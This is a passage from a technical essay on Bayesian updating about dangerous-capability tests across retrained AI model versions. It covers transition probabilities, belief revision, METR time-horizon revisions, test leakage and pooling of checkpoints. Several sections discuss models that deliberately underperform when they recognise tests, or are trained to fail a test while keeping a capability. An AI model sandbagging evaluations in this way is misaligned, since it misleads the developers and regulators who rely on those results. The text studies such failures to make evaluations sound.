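Even a slight suspicion that test results are clustered can greatly weaken the conclusion drawn from a long run of passes. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who assumes the results are independent can be 99% confident that the system's failure rate is below 0.0047%. With a 0.35% suspicion of clustering, the assessor can be 99% confident only that the rate is below 10%.

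The result depends on pessimistic assumptions at every step, though. The worst-case prior assigns all the suspicion to perfect correlation and a rate exactly at the threshold. It also sets the safe version's rate as high as the developer's stated beliefs allow, which makes a long clean record unlikely under that version. If the rate could be zero, a clean record never raises the probability of H. Even if only half of the 80% is assigned to a rate of zero, the probability levels off at about 10%. Salako and Zhao think that a simple reactor protection system might be free of faults but that the software in a self-driving car can't be. Similarly, a weak AI model may have no chance of taking over a network, but this is harder to believe of a frontier model with a large token budget.

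After 300 clean attempts, the developer should look for a different kind of evidence to rule out the pessimistic explanations, as Salako and Zhao advise, rather than conclude that version 1 is probably dangerous. A person could complete the takeover with the same environment and tools, and check that the grader marks it as a success. The developer could also read some transcripts to see whether the model failed because it couldn't do the hacking or because a tool stopped working.

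Salako and Zhao warn that the Klotz model assumes the same dependence throughout testing. It doesn't cover cases where engineers stop after a failure, repair the software and then resume testing.

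## When the model changes between tests

After a developer retrains a model, earlier test results are only indirect evidence about the new version, so each version needs its own hypothesis. H1 is the claim that version 1 completes the network takeover in at least one attempt in ten, and H2 is the same claim about version 2.

Transition probabilities link the two hypotheses. They are the chances that a capability appears or disappears when one version replaces another. Suppose retraining has a 5% chance of removing the capability from a version that has it, and a 15% chance of adding it to a version that doesn't. Like test A's error rates, these figures are invented.

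### From one version to the next

Version 2 can have the capability because version 1 had it and kept it, or because version 1 lacked it and gained it. Adding the two probabilities gives

P(H2) = 0.95 × P(H1) + 0.15 × (1 − P(H1)).

With the usual prior of 0.20 for H1, the probability of H2 is 0.31 before any testing. Statisticians call this calculation the prediction step. The developer then updates on results from version 2 as usual.

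Suppose test A is negative on version 1 and positive on version 2. The negative result lowers the probability of H1 from 20% to 5.9%. The prediction step then gives H2 a probability of 19.7%, and the positive result raises it to 49.5%. If A is instead positive on version 1 and negative on version 2, the positive result raises the probability of H1 from 20% to 50%. The prediction step then gives H2 a probability of 55%, and the negative result lowers it to 23.4%.

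| Results on test A | One unchanged version | Retrained between the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, then positive | 20% | 49.5% |
| Positive, then negative | 20% | 23.4% |

The last column is consistent with order-independence because its two rows contain different evidence, not the same evidence in a different order. In one row, version 1 tested negative and version 2 tested positive. In the other, version 1 tested positive and version 2 tested negative.

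These figures assume that test A works equally well on both versions, which it may not. They also depend heavily on the transition probabilities. A developer might estimate the chance that retraining adds the capability by looking at earlier versions that it tested thoroughly before and after similar retraining. If 3 out of 20 versions without the capability gained it, the estimate is 15%, but the 95% interval runs from 3% to 38%. Across that range, a negative on version 1 and a positive on version 2 give H2 a probability between 27% and 74%. A developer that can't justify choosing one figure in the range may have to use a conservative bound.

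### Results that arrive late

Results don't always arrive in the order of the versions they describe. Suppose a backlog delays scoring of the suite's run on version 1 until after the result for version 2 arrives. The developer starts with 31% for H2 and raises it to 64% when A comes back positive on version 2. Then it learns that A was negative on version 1.

The developer can work out how much the late result should change the probability of H2 by considering 1,000 hypothetical models that go through the same retraining. Afterwards, 310 have the capability: 190 that had it before and 120 that gained it. Test A would have been negative on the old versions of 134 of these, or 43%. The other 690 lack the capability after retraining: 10 lost it and 680 never had it. Test A would have been negative on the old versions of 546 of these, or 79%. The late result therefore has a likelihood ratio of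 0.43/0.79, about 0.55, for H2. It lowers the probability of H2 from 64% to 49.5%, the same figure the developer would have reached if the results had arrived in the order of the versions.

| What the developer does with the late negative | Probability of H2 |
|---|---|
| Counts it as a result on version 1 | 49.5% |
| Counts it as a result on version 2 | 31% |
| Ignores it as out of date | 64% |

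The mistake in the second row is easy to make if the log records only the model's name and when each result arrived, because two versions can share a name, as AISI's two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview did. The log also needs to record the exact version that produced each result and what the developer changed between versions.

A result on version 2 also changes the estimate for version 1. If A was negative on version 1, the probability of H1 is 5.9%. A positive result on version 2 raises it to 14%, because A may have missed a capability that version 1 already had. This matters if customers still use version 1 or if someone has stolen its weights.

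### Revising beliefs and updating them

Database researchers face a similar problem. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguish revision, which adds new information about a world that has stayed the same, from update, which records a change in the world, such as a 5% raise in an employee's salary. They argue that the standard rules for revision need drastic changes before they can describe update.

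The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* illustrates the difference with someone who knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. She should conclude that there is no magazine if she hears that there is a book, but not if she hears that somebody has since *put* a book on the table, because the magazine may have been there already. The encyclopedia follows Katsuno and Mendelzon in suggesting that each sentence be given a time, so that "There is a book on the table at noon", if true, stays true even if somebody later removes the book.

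H1 and H2 carry version labels for the same reason. A corrected score for version 1 requires revision, and news of the retraining requires update. A positive result on version 2 after a negative result on version 1 is harder to classify, because the model may have gained the capability or the first test may have missed it.

An update rule tends to treat an observation as the result of a change in the world. *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination* (2016) describes an account of this kind by Craig Boutilier, in which the reasoner considers each state the world may have been in and asks how it would most plausibly have changed to make the observation true.

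Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, show how this can go wrong. A woman parks her car with a full tank and goes indoors. When she comes out, the car is where she left it, but a moment later she notices that the tank is no longer full. She might suspect that her husband borrowed the car while she was inside. But under Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules, as Friedman and Halpern interpret them, odd events happen as late as possible, so she concludes that the fuel vanished after she came out. This kind of update can't correct beliefs about the past.

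A developer can avoid this mistake by giving a probability to every possible history of the two versions.

| History of the capability | Negative on 1, positive on 2 | Positive on 1, negative on 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In both versions | 14.0% | 20.2% |
| Gained in retraining | 35.5% | 3.2% |
| Lost in retraining | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| In neither version | 50.3% | 72.3% |

The probability of H2 is the sum of the first two rows. After a negative and then a positive, the most likely history is that neither version has the capability and the positive was a false alarm. The next most likely is that the model gained the capability in retraining, which is much more likely than the test having missed it in version 1.

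Friedman and Halpern conclude that revision and update are both forms of conditioning, the operation behind Bayes' theorem, and differ mainly in what the reasoner believes beforehand about how the world can change. They also show that attaching times to the statements makes update very close to revision. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, likewise finds that the two differ less than most accounts suggest, and attributes the difference to two logical properties that take a stronger form in revision. Ordinary Bayesian updating is therefore enough for a developer that labels its hypotheses by model version.

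But labels don't supply the transition probabilities. Friedman and Halpern prove that update preserves correct beliefs when the reasoner learns enough about what changed. They find that condition plausible for databases but less so for AI systems that reason about actions. A developer that has retrained a model usually doesn't know exactly what changed, unlike the clerk who enters Joe's rise.

### How old evidence fades

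The prediction step simplifies to P(H2) = 0.15 + 0.8 × P(H1), where 0.8 is one minus the chances of a loss and a gain. P(H1) is 5.9% after a negative result on version 1 and 50% after a positive one, a gap of 44 percentage points. Each round of retraining multiplies this gap by 0.8, so it falls to 35 points after one round and halves about every three rounds.

| Changes since the test on version 1 | Newest version, after a negative | Newest version, after a positive | Gap in points |
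|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 50.0% | 44 |
| 1 | 19.7% | 55.0% | 35 |
| 3 | 39.6% | 62.2% | 23 |
| 5 | 52.4% | 66.8% | 14 |
| 10 | 67.6% | 72.3% | 5 |

Both columns approach 75%, the level at which gains and losses balance. If version 1 passes and the developer then retrains it five times without further tests, the developer can't keep quoting 5.9%, because under its own assumptions the newest version is more likely than not to have the capability.

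If retraining never removes a capability, the 0.8 becomes 0.85 and both columns approach 100%. This assumption matters more after a conclusive success. Suppose testers watch version 1 complete the takeover so often that no doubt about H1 remains. With a 5% chance of loss, the probability falls to 95% for version 2 and 91% for version 3, and negative results can lower it further. With no chance of loss, it stays at 100% for every later version, however many tests those versions pass. Assuming no loss is cautious, but it would prevent a developer from treating any test result as evidence that retraining had removed the capability.

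Some developers may prefer a simpler method, such as giving old evidence less weight. Suppose a developer raises the likelihood ratio of every result except the latest to the power of 0.8. If both results come from an unchanged version 1, a negative followed by a positive gives odds of 0.25 × 0.25^0.8 × 4, or a probability of 24.8%. A positive followed by a negative gives 15.9%. The discount makes the probability depend on the order of the results, when it should be 20% either way because both describe the same version.

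Applying the discount only when the version changes removes this fault, but no single power gives the right weight to both negative and positive results. As evidence about version 2, a negative on version 1 has a ratio of 0.55 instead of 0.25, which corresponds to a power of 0.44. A positive on version 1 has a ratio of 2.7 instead of 4, which corresponds to a power of 0.72. Retraining weakens the negative more because it adds the capability to 120 of the 1,000 imagined models and removes it from only 10. Many of the models that end up with the capability lacked it when A tested them, so a negative on version 1 is weak evidence that version 2 lacks it.

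### Better elicitation

A developer can also create a new version without changing the weights, by giving the model more tokens or better scaffolding, as Google's Project Naptime did with GPT-4 Turbo. These changes are much less likely to cause a loss, because a user who does worse with the new tools can usually go back to the old ones. If the chance of a loss is zero and the chance of a gain is 30%, the probability with the new tools is 34% after a negative result with the old ones.

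Testers sometimes expect such gains before anyone has made them. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) notes that METR thought its results for OpenAI's o1 were probably underestimates, because the agents had limited computing time and METR had little time to improve their scaffolding. Outsiders can also build better tools after a release. If H describes the model as attackers use it, their progress creates new versions even when the developer changes nothing.

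If the model hasn't changed and the testers have only learned to ask better questions, the later test is more sensitive and the calculation needs no transition probability. Suppose the first run of test A used the careless prompting described earlier, so that its negative had a ratio of 0.67. A positive from a second, careful run has the usual ratio of 4. If the runs are otherwise independent, the two results together give H1 a probability of 40%, in either order.

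### Retraining after a positive result

A developer may retrain version 1 *because* A came back positive, to try to remove the capability. The transition probabilities then depend on the test result, unlike in the examples so far. Suppose that after a negative result the developer continues ordinary training, with the same 5% and 15% chances as before. After a positive result, it gives the model special training that has a 60% chance of removing the capability if it is there and a 2% chance of adding it if it isn't.

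A positive on version 1 still raises the probability of H1 to 50%. The special training brings the probability of H2 down to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 21%, and a negative on version 2 then lowers it to 6.2%. With the ordinary transition probabilities, the same two results would give 23.4%. How reassuring the negative retest is depends largely on how well the developer thinks the special training works.

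| Chance that special training removes the capability | H2 before the retest | H2 after a negative retest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48.5% | 19.1% |
| 30% | 36.0% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 21.0% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 6.0% | 1.6% |

A developer that has just spent weeks training a model to remove a capability is likely to be optimistic that the training worked. It should base its estimate of the removal rate on evidence from other models, because a single negative result on version 2 could mean either that the capability is gone or that the test suite missed it. The training may also have taught the model to fail test A while leaving the capability intact, which would make test A less reliable.

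A decision to retrain, like a decision to stop testing, adds no evidence about H1 if it depends only on recorded results. But if an unrecorded worry prompted the retraining, the decision is evidence that H1 is true.

Suppose an engineer finds that the positive on version 1 came from a scoring fault. The developer should put H1 back to 20%, but deleting everything that followed from the faulty result would give the wrong answer for H2, because version 2 did receive the special training. With that training, the probability of H2 is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8, or 9.6%, and the negative on version 2 lowers it to 2.6%.

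Bova and colleagues say that reporting risks only after safety measures are in place is one of the barriers to effective testing. They fear that further training will then go ahead no matter how dangerous the model was before those measures. A regulator would also be unable to check the calculation above, because it starts from the result on version 1.

### How close the old version was

The prediction step has so far used a result on version 1 only to update the probability of H1. This isn't quite right, because H1 covers only whether version 1 reaches a threshold, and its distance from that threshold also affects the probability of H2. A version that succeeds in 9% of attempts needs a much smaller improvement to make H2 true than one that succeeds in 1%.

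Suppose that, if H1 is false, the success rate is equally likely to be 9% or 1%, and that retraining lifts a version with the 9% rate over the threshold 29% of the time and a version with the 1% rate 1% of the time. The average chance of a gain is still 15%. But if version 1 fails all ten attempts, the 9% rate becomes less plausible, and the chance of a gain drops to 9.4%. A near miss, such as completing most of the 32 steps, would raise that chance.

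The developer can allow for this by keeping a probability for each possible success rate, as it would when one version makes several attempts, and deciding how retraining might change each rate.

### A model of rising danger

Bova and colleagues track a model's abilities on a continuous scale instead of asking whether they pass one threshold. They assume that a single number can express how dangerous an AI system is. The true level of danger, y, is hidden and tends to rise as systems improve. Tests cover different levels, and a test aimed above y is always negative. The estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test has detected danger.

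How well ŷ follows y depends on the sensitivity of the tests, which can vary with the level of danger. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the probability that every test between a lower level z and the true level misses is

e^(−k(y − z)).

This is also the probability that the estimate is no higher than z. If the true level is 6 and k is 0.5, there is a 61% chance that the estimate is 5 or lower. If k is 2, the chance is 14%. Unless the true level is near the bottom of the scale, the estimate is on average 1/k too low, which is 2 units when k is 0.5 and half a unit when k is 2.

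Their illustrations use a scale from 0 to 10, with a danger threshold at 5, and the true level rises by one unit each period. The table uses values of k that fit the figures they report. It gives the chance that the tests still haven't detected the crossing when the true level reaches 10, and the average delay when they do detect it.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of missing the crossing | Average delay if detected |
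|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | Almost none | 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 40% | 1.27 periods |

The delay in the last row is shorter than in the second only because it excludes the 40% of cases in which the tests never detect the crossing. If the threshold lies beyond the point where testing becomes weak, even the developer with better tests at lower levels has more than an 80% chance of missing it.

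Bova and colleagues still advise against putting every test above the threshold, because the developer would then see little sign of danger until it had passed the threshold. Testing only near the current estimate is also risky, because if that estimate is too low, the developer will build its next tests in the wrong place. They recommend splitting the budget between the two kinds of test. They also simulate a market in which competition cuts spending on new tests. Early investment improves the estimates at first, but they fall far behind just after the threshold.

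Bova and colleagues assume that a test repeated on a more capable version of the system gives the same result as before, so only tests between the old level and the new one can add information. If k is 0.5, the estimate is 3 and the true level rises from 5 to 6, the estimate has a 61% chance of staying at 3.

Bova and colleagues mention an alternative in which the developer keeps 3 as a lower bound but every test above it can produce a fresh result on the new version. The estimate would then have only a 22% chance of staying at 3, because tests that missed the danger last time could detect it this time. They mostly use the first approach because it is simpler. Real suites probably fall between the two, since a new version may solve one task that the old version failed but fail another again because the task is broken.

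In both approaches the estimate can rise but never fall. This makes sense if systems keep getting more capable and tests never give false positives. Bova and colleagues assume there are no false positives, but accept that they are plausible in practice and that allowing for them would complicate the model. They also found it hard to infer a test's sensitivity from published evaluations, and left a full case study to later work.

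The assumption matters a great deal with a test like A, which gives a false alarm one time in five. If a developer runs A once on each of five harmless versions, and the false alarms are independent, there is a 67% chance of at least one positive. After that positive, a developer whose estimate can't fall would treat every later version as dangerous, whereas one using H1, H2 and the transition probabilities could lower its estimate as later versions passed. The transition probabilities would also let it account for training that removes a capability.

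## Running the same suite on successive versions

Developers usually test a new version with the suite they used on the old one, so any error in the suite can affect both scores. If the error raises or lowers both equally, it cancels out when the developer subtracts one score from the other. A shared suite is therefore good for measuring how much the model has changed, though it doesn't make it easier to tell how capable the new version is.

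### Change and level

Suppose suite effects have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and random noise in each run has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the two errors are independent, their variances add.

| What the developer estimates | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One version's level | 8² + 3² = 73 | 8.5 points |
| Change between versions, same suite | 3² + 3² = 18 | 4.2 points |
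| Change between versions, two different suites | 73 + 73 = 146 | 12.1 points |

If version 1 scores 40% and version 2 scores 50% on the same suite, the 95% interval for the improvement is 2 to 18 points. The developer can be fairly sure that the model improved, even though the interval for version 2's level is 33% to 67%. With a different suite for version 2, the interval for the improvement would be −14 to 34 points. Nine times as many runs would cut the noise in each score to 1 point. The standard deviation of the change on one suite would then be 1.4 points, but the standard deviation of the level would still be 8.1 points.

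A developer that needs to know a model's capability level can measure version 1 thoroughly by other means, then add the change that the suite shows. If the thorough measurement has a standard deviation of 2, the estimate for version 2 has a standard deviation of 4.7 instead of 8.5.

Using the same suite helps only to the extent that it affects both versions equally. If the two suite effects have correlation r, the variance of the change is 2 × 8² × (1 − r) + 18. At r = 0.8 the standard deviation is 6.6. When r is below about 0.57, the suite measures the change between versions less precisely than it measures the level of either one. The correlation could be that low if version 2 has a new tool that lets it work around a broken task, or if it saw some of the answers in training.

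### What METR's revisions changed

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in how long the tasks take people. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. But ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the trend too.

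METR found a similar contrast when it moved its tests to new software. On the old suite, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old software (95% interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes with the new (39 to 150). These intervals largely overlap, but when METR (2026) compared the scores task by task, o3 did significantly better with the old software. The intervals include the uncertainty from sampling different tasks, so they overstate the uncertainty in a comparison that uses the same tasks.

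In January 2026 METR also revised the suite, increasing it from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, generally because descriptions were confusing, scoring was faulty or models could easily cheat. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
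| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The weights of these models were the same as before, and METR attributes only a small share of the shifts to the new software. The revision changed many estimates at once, by different factors and in different directions. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 61 times on the new one, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Comparing Claude Opus 4.5's new figure with GPT-5's old one would overstate the rise as 2.3-fold, when it was 2.1-fold on the old suite and 1.5-fold on the new.

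A correction in March moved the estimates again without any new attempts. METR models the probability of success on a task that takes people time t as

σ(β(log h − log t)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software had mistakenly penalised steep slopes. METR (2026) explains that this tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those of earlier models. A developer should therefore keep every version's result on every task, so that it can recalculate all its estimates when it finds a fault like this.

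Even a correct curve is unreliable where the suite has few tasks. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Equal ratios between time horizons may also represent unequal improvements. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

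METR's next update came in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing new AI evaluations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A developer that adds harder tasks should also run some old model versions on them. Otherwise it can't separate the effect of the new tasks from that of the new model.

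### How a later positive changes an earlier negative

Suite C, from the earlier example, has a 30% chance of being unable to detect the takeover capability. If it can detect the capability, it still misses it in one run out of five. It never gives a false positive. After three negatives on version 1, the probability of H1 is 7.1%. The developer then retrains the model, with the usual 5% chance of losing the capability and 15% chance of gaining it, and version 2 tests positive.

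H2 is now certain, but the probability of H1 falls to 1.3%. Of the 1,000 imagined versions, 861 passed all three runs. About 300 of these were tested with a blind suite, which can't produce a positive after retraining either. Another 560 lacked the capability and were tested with a working suite. Retraining gives 84 of those 560 the capability, and C detects it in 67. Only about one version had the capability and still passed a working suite three times, and it contributes less than one of the 68 positives.

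The positive on version 2 shows that C works, so the three negatives now count in full and alone would put H1 at 0.2%. But a capable version 2 is more likely to have come from a capable version 1, which raises the probability to 1.3%. If version 1 had passed only one run, the positive on version 2 would have made H1 more probable, as it did for test A.

| Negatives on version 1 | H1 before testing version 2 | H1 after a positive on version 2 |
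|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 24.1% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 7.0% | Practically zero |

Version 2 has in effect served as a positive control for C, though C may still be blind to the route that version 1 would have taken. If the developer repaired C between the tests, the positive result shows only that the repaired suite works. False positives also weaken the inference. If C came out positive in 5% of the runs that should be negative, whether or not it was blind, the probability of H1 would fall only to 3.7%.

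A suite that never comes out positive becomes more suspect with each new version. Suppose the developer runs C once on each of ten successive versions and every result is negative. The probability that C is blind rises from 30% to 68%, because a working suite would probably have detected the capability by then. Ten negatives on one unchanged version would have raised it only to 35%. The probability that version 10 has the capability is 48%, while a developer certain that C works would put it at 4%. The 48% depends on the assumed 15% chance of a gain in each round, but any developer that expects its models to acquire a capability eventually should worry about a suite that has never detected it.

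### Error rates that drift

So far we have assumed that the suite has the same error rates for every version, but training can change them. If test tasks leak into the training data, version 2 may pass by remembering answers, which raises the rate of false positives. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the benchmark. If version 2 recognises tests and underperforms on purpose, the rate of false negatives rises.

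Suppose version 1 tested negative on A, so that H2 starts at 19.7%. The table compares three cases for version 2.

| Case | Positive if H2 is true | Positive if H2 is false | H2 after a positive | H2 after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 0.8 | 0.2 | 49.5% | 5.8% |
| Leaked answers turn half of all failures into passes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 26.9% | 5.8% |
| A capable version deliberately fails half the tests it would have passed | 0.4 | 0.2 | 32.9% | 15.5% |

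The leak makes a positive result much weaker evidence, but a negative result is as reassuring as before because the leak halves its probability whether or not H2 is true. Deliberate underperformance makes both results weaker evidence.

Drift is especially harmful when the developer wants to measure change, because the suite's error no longer cancels when scores from two versions are compared. Leaked test questions look like a gain in capability, and deliberate failure by the model looks like a loss, which is what a developer hopes to see after training a model to remove a capability.

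Evaluators can check for leaks by comparing results on public and private tasks. About 15% of METR's suite is public. Leaving those tasks out changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10% for most models, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few public machine-learning tasks on which it far outscored Claude Opus 4.5, including one where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

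A leak would produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR also notes that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this kind of task, and suspects that the drop just shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the score. A gap between public and private scores is a reason to investigate, and its likelihood ratio depends on how often a real improvement would produce a gap as large.

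Developers now routinely address these problems when testing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has sections on decontamination (dealing with test material in the training data), possible underperformance in dangerous-capability tests, and inhibiting the model's internal representations of being tested. Anthropic also tested "helpful-only" snapshots without safety training, which are less likely to fail a test by refusing to try.

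Anthropic tested several snapshots from the training process. As with earlier Claude 4 models, some did better on biological and chemical risks and others on cyber or autonomy. To be cautious, it compiled the scores of every snapshot, and many of its dangerous-capability results come from the highest-scoring one. This makes a missed capability less likely but can distort comparisons between models. With run noise of 3 points, the best of five equally able snapshots scores 3.5 points above their true level on average, and the best of ten scores 4.6 points above it. A developer that tested five snapshots of one model and ten of the next would see an average rise of 1.1 points even if ability had not changed.

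### Whether to pool two checkpoints

When two versions of a model are very similar, a developer may want to pool their results. In AISI's tests, an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10. Should the developer treat these as 9 successes in 20 attempts?

Suppose both checkpoints have the same success rate, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The probability of getting three successes and then six is

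120 × 210 × 9! × 11! / 21! = 0.0071.

If each checkpoint has its own rate, and all rates are again equally likely, every total from 0 to 10 has probability 1/11. The probability of this pair of totals is then 1/121, or 0.0083. The Bayes factor for equal rates over different rates is the pair's probability under equal rates divided by this number, which is 0.86. Starting from even odds, the probability of equal rates falls only to 46%, so the results barely help the developer decide.

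The decision still affects what the developer believes about the later checkpoint.

| Treatment of the results | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Probability that the success rate is above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pool them | 45% | 33% |
| Keep them separate | 58% | 73% |
| Average the two, weighted by their probabilities | 52% | 54% |

Averaging is better than picking one because it doesn't require the developer to pretend to know whether the rates are equal. For the 10% threshold in H, the choice makes almost no difference, because the early checkpoint's results alone give a 98% probability that its rate is above 10%.

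The Bayes factor depends on what the developer expected. If it was sure that the later checkpoint could not be worse, the factor would be 0.48, or about two to one in favour of an improvement. The later checkpoint also finished the second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. If the early checkpoint had failed all ten attempts at that simulation, the same developer would get a combined factor of 0.15, treating the two simulations as separate evidence. More attempts would help most. If the early checkpoint succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts and the later one in 60 of 100, even the developer with no expectation of improvement would have odds of about 1,600 to 1 against equal rates.

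All this assumes the testers gave both checkpoints the same tools and number of tokens. If they didn't, they are comparing two versions in the wider sense, and a difference in success rates may not come from the weights.

### Using earlier models' answers

A developer that has run a suite on many versions of a model has a record of which questions each version got right. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) use records like this to estimate a new model's score from a fraction of the questions.

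The program represents each old model as a short list of numbers for its abilities, and each question as a matching list for the abilities it requires. To predict the probability of a right answer, it multiplies the two lists item by item, adds the products and puts the total through an S-shaped curve. It first assumes that a new model has roughly the average abilities of the old ones, then revises this estimate after each answer. It favours questions that would be most informative about the model's abilities and questions whose results are hard to predict. If it chose by unpredictability alone, it would ask a question with a 50% predicted chance of success five times as often as one with a 1% or 99% chance.

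The estimate is the average predicted score plus a correction for the answers that the model actually gives:

estimate = average prediction + average of (result − prediction) / (N × q).

Here N is the number of questions in the suite and q is the probability that the program picked that question. If it picks all questions equally often, N × q is 1, and the correction is the amount by which the model beats its predictions. For example, if the average prediction is 60% and the model does 5 points better than predicted on the questions asked, the estimate is 65%. If the program is four times as likely to pick one question as another, the gap between result and prediction on the first question counts a quarter as much.

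With the correction, bad predictions widen the interval but don't bias the estimate. Old models' answers affect which questions the new model gets, but they don't count as evidence that it will do equally well, so the developer needs no transition probability. On two collections of benchmarks, Wu and colleagues matched the precision of random questioning with as few as a fifth of the questions.

The guarantee from Wu and colleagues covers only the score on that fixed set of questions, so a suite full of broken tasks would produce a precise estimate of a misleading score. The guarantee is also approximate and relies on large samples. Wu and colleagues calculated that with 1,200 questions, one simple way of making it exact would give an interval wider than the scale from 0% to 100%. Their overall method suits benchmarks with thousands of questions, but would be of little use for a dangerous-capability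 suite with ten long tasks.

The developer must also fix the number of questions in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) lets the developer stop after any question by having the imaginary gamblers described earlier bet against each possible score.

Hsu and Shekhar find that a mismatch between the predictions and the new model's answers slows this down. Choosing questions too unevenly also slows it, because the gamblers must bet less in case a rarely chosen question comes up. Choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than the cleverer rules. Predictions from old records are also least accurate for a version that has just gained a new ability, so the savings may be smallest when the developer most needs a quick answer.

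### Predicting harmful uplift from benchmarks

Some capability hypotheses concern what a person can do with a model, and testing them requires trials with people that can take months. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to predict the results for minor new versions. They measure harmful uplift as

U = performance with the model / performance without it,

so U = 2 means that the model doubles people's performance on a harmful task. They would use trials on older models to estimate how U depends on benchmark scores:

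U ≈ β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ,

where each BM is a benchmark score and each β is the weight that best fits the past trials. The benchmarks would differ by danger, with biology exams in the formula for biological weapons and exploit-writing tests in the one for cyberattacks. The developer would run new human trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a set threshold.

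There are too few trials to estimate the weights with any confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, four of which give no figure for U. They also criticise existing studies for small samples and missing control groups. No task has results for more than a few models. If there were as many benchmarks as trials, the formula would normally fit the past results exactly and might predict nothing.

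The trials they list also show why it is risky to combine figures from different studies. Two of Anthropic's tested several models on the same task:

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a plan for acquiring bioweapons | 1.5 | 2.5 | Not tested |
| Reconstruct a virus | 1.32 | 1.82 | 1.97 |

Opus 4 gave more uplift than 3.7 Sonnet in both trials, though by different amounts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card reports an uplift of 2.1 from an earlier acquisition trial. Comparing that figure directly with Opus 4.5's 1.97 would make the newer model look less helpful. A regression needs a term for each study, just as a comparison of versions has to account for which suite was used.

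Drift in the benchmarks would carry over into the predictions. Suppose past trials show that U rises by 0.05 for each benchmark point. If version 2 scores 20 points higher than a version with a measured uplift of 1.5, the formula predicts 2.5. If half of that rise comes from leaked questions, the prediction should be 2.0. Underperformance on the benchmarks is more dangerous, because the predicted uplift may stay below the threshold that would prompt a human trial.

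The relationship between benchmarks and real work may also change. Naam compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark results with OpenAI's data on how its models perform on real research tasks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that the extrapolations greatly overestimate the length of task that models can complete, and that the gap is growing. His evidence concerns research rather than harmful uplift, but weights fitted to last year's models could go out of date in the same way. Developers should therefore run some of their spot checks on versions with unusual training, even when the predicted uplift is low.

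## How far an old version's record supports claims about its replacement

So far, the developer has needed transition probabilities to apply a result from version 1 to version 2, and these may be little better than guesses. Safety engineers have the same problem when they modify a reactor's protection system or a self-driving car. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, notes that some engineering standards and guidelines allow evidence from before a change but don't specify how much weight to give it. IEC 61508 is stricter and allows evidence from past use only if the system and conditions were identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think there is a reasonable case that this is too strict, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable.

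### Discounting the old record

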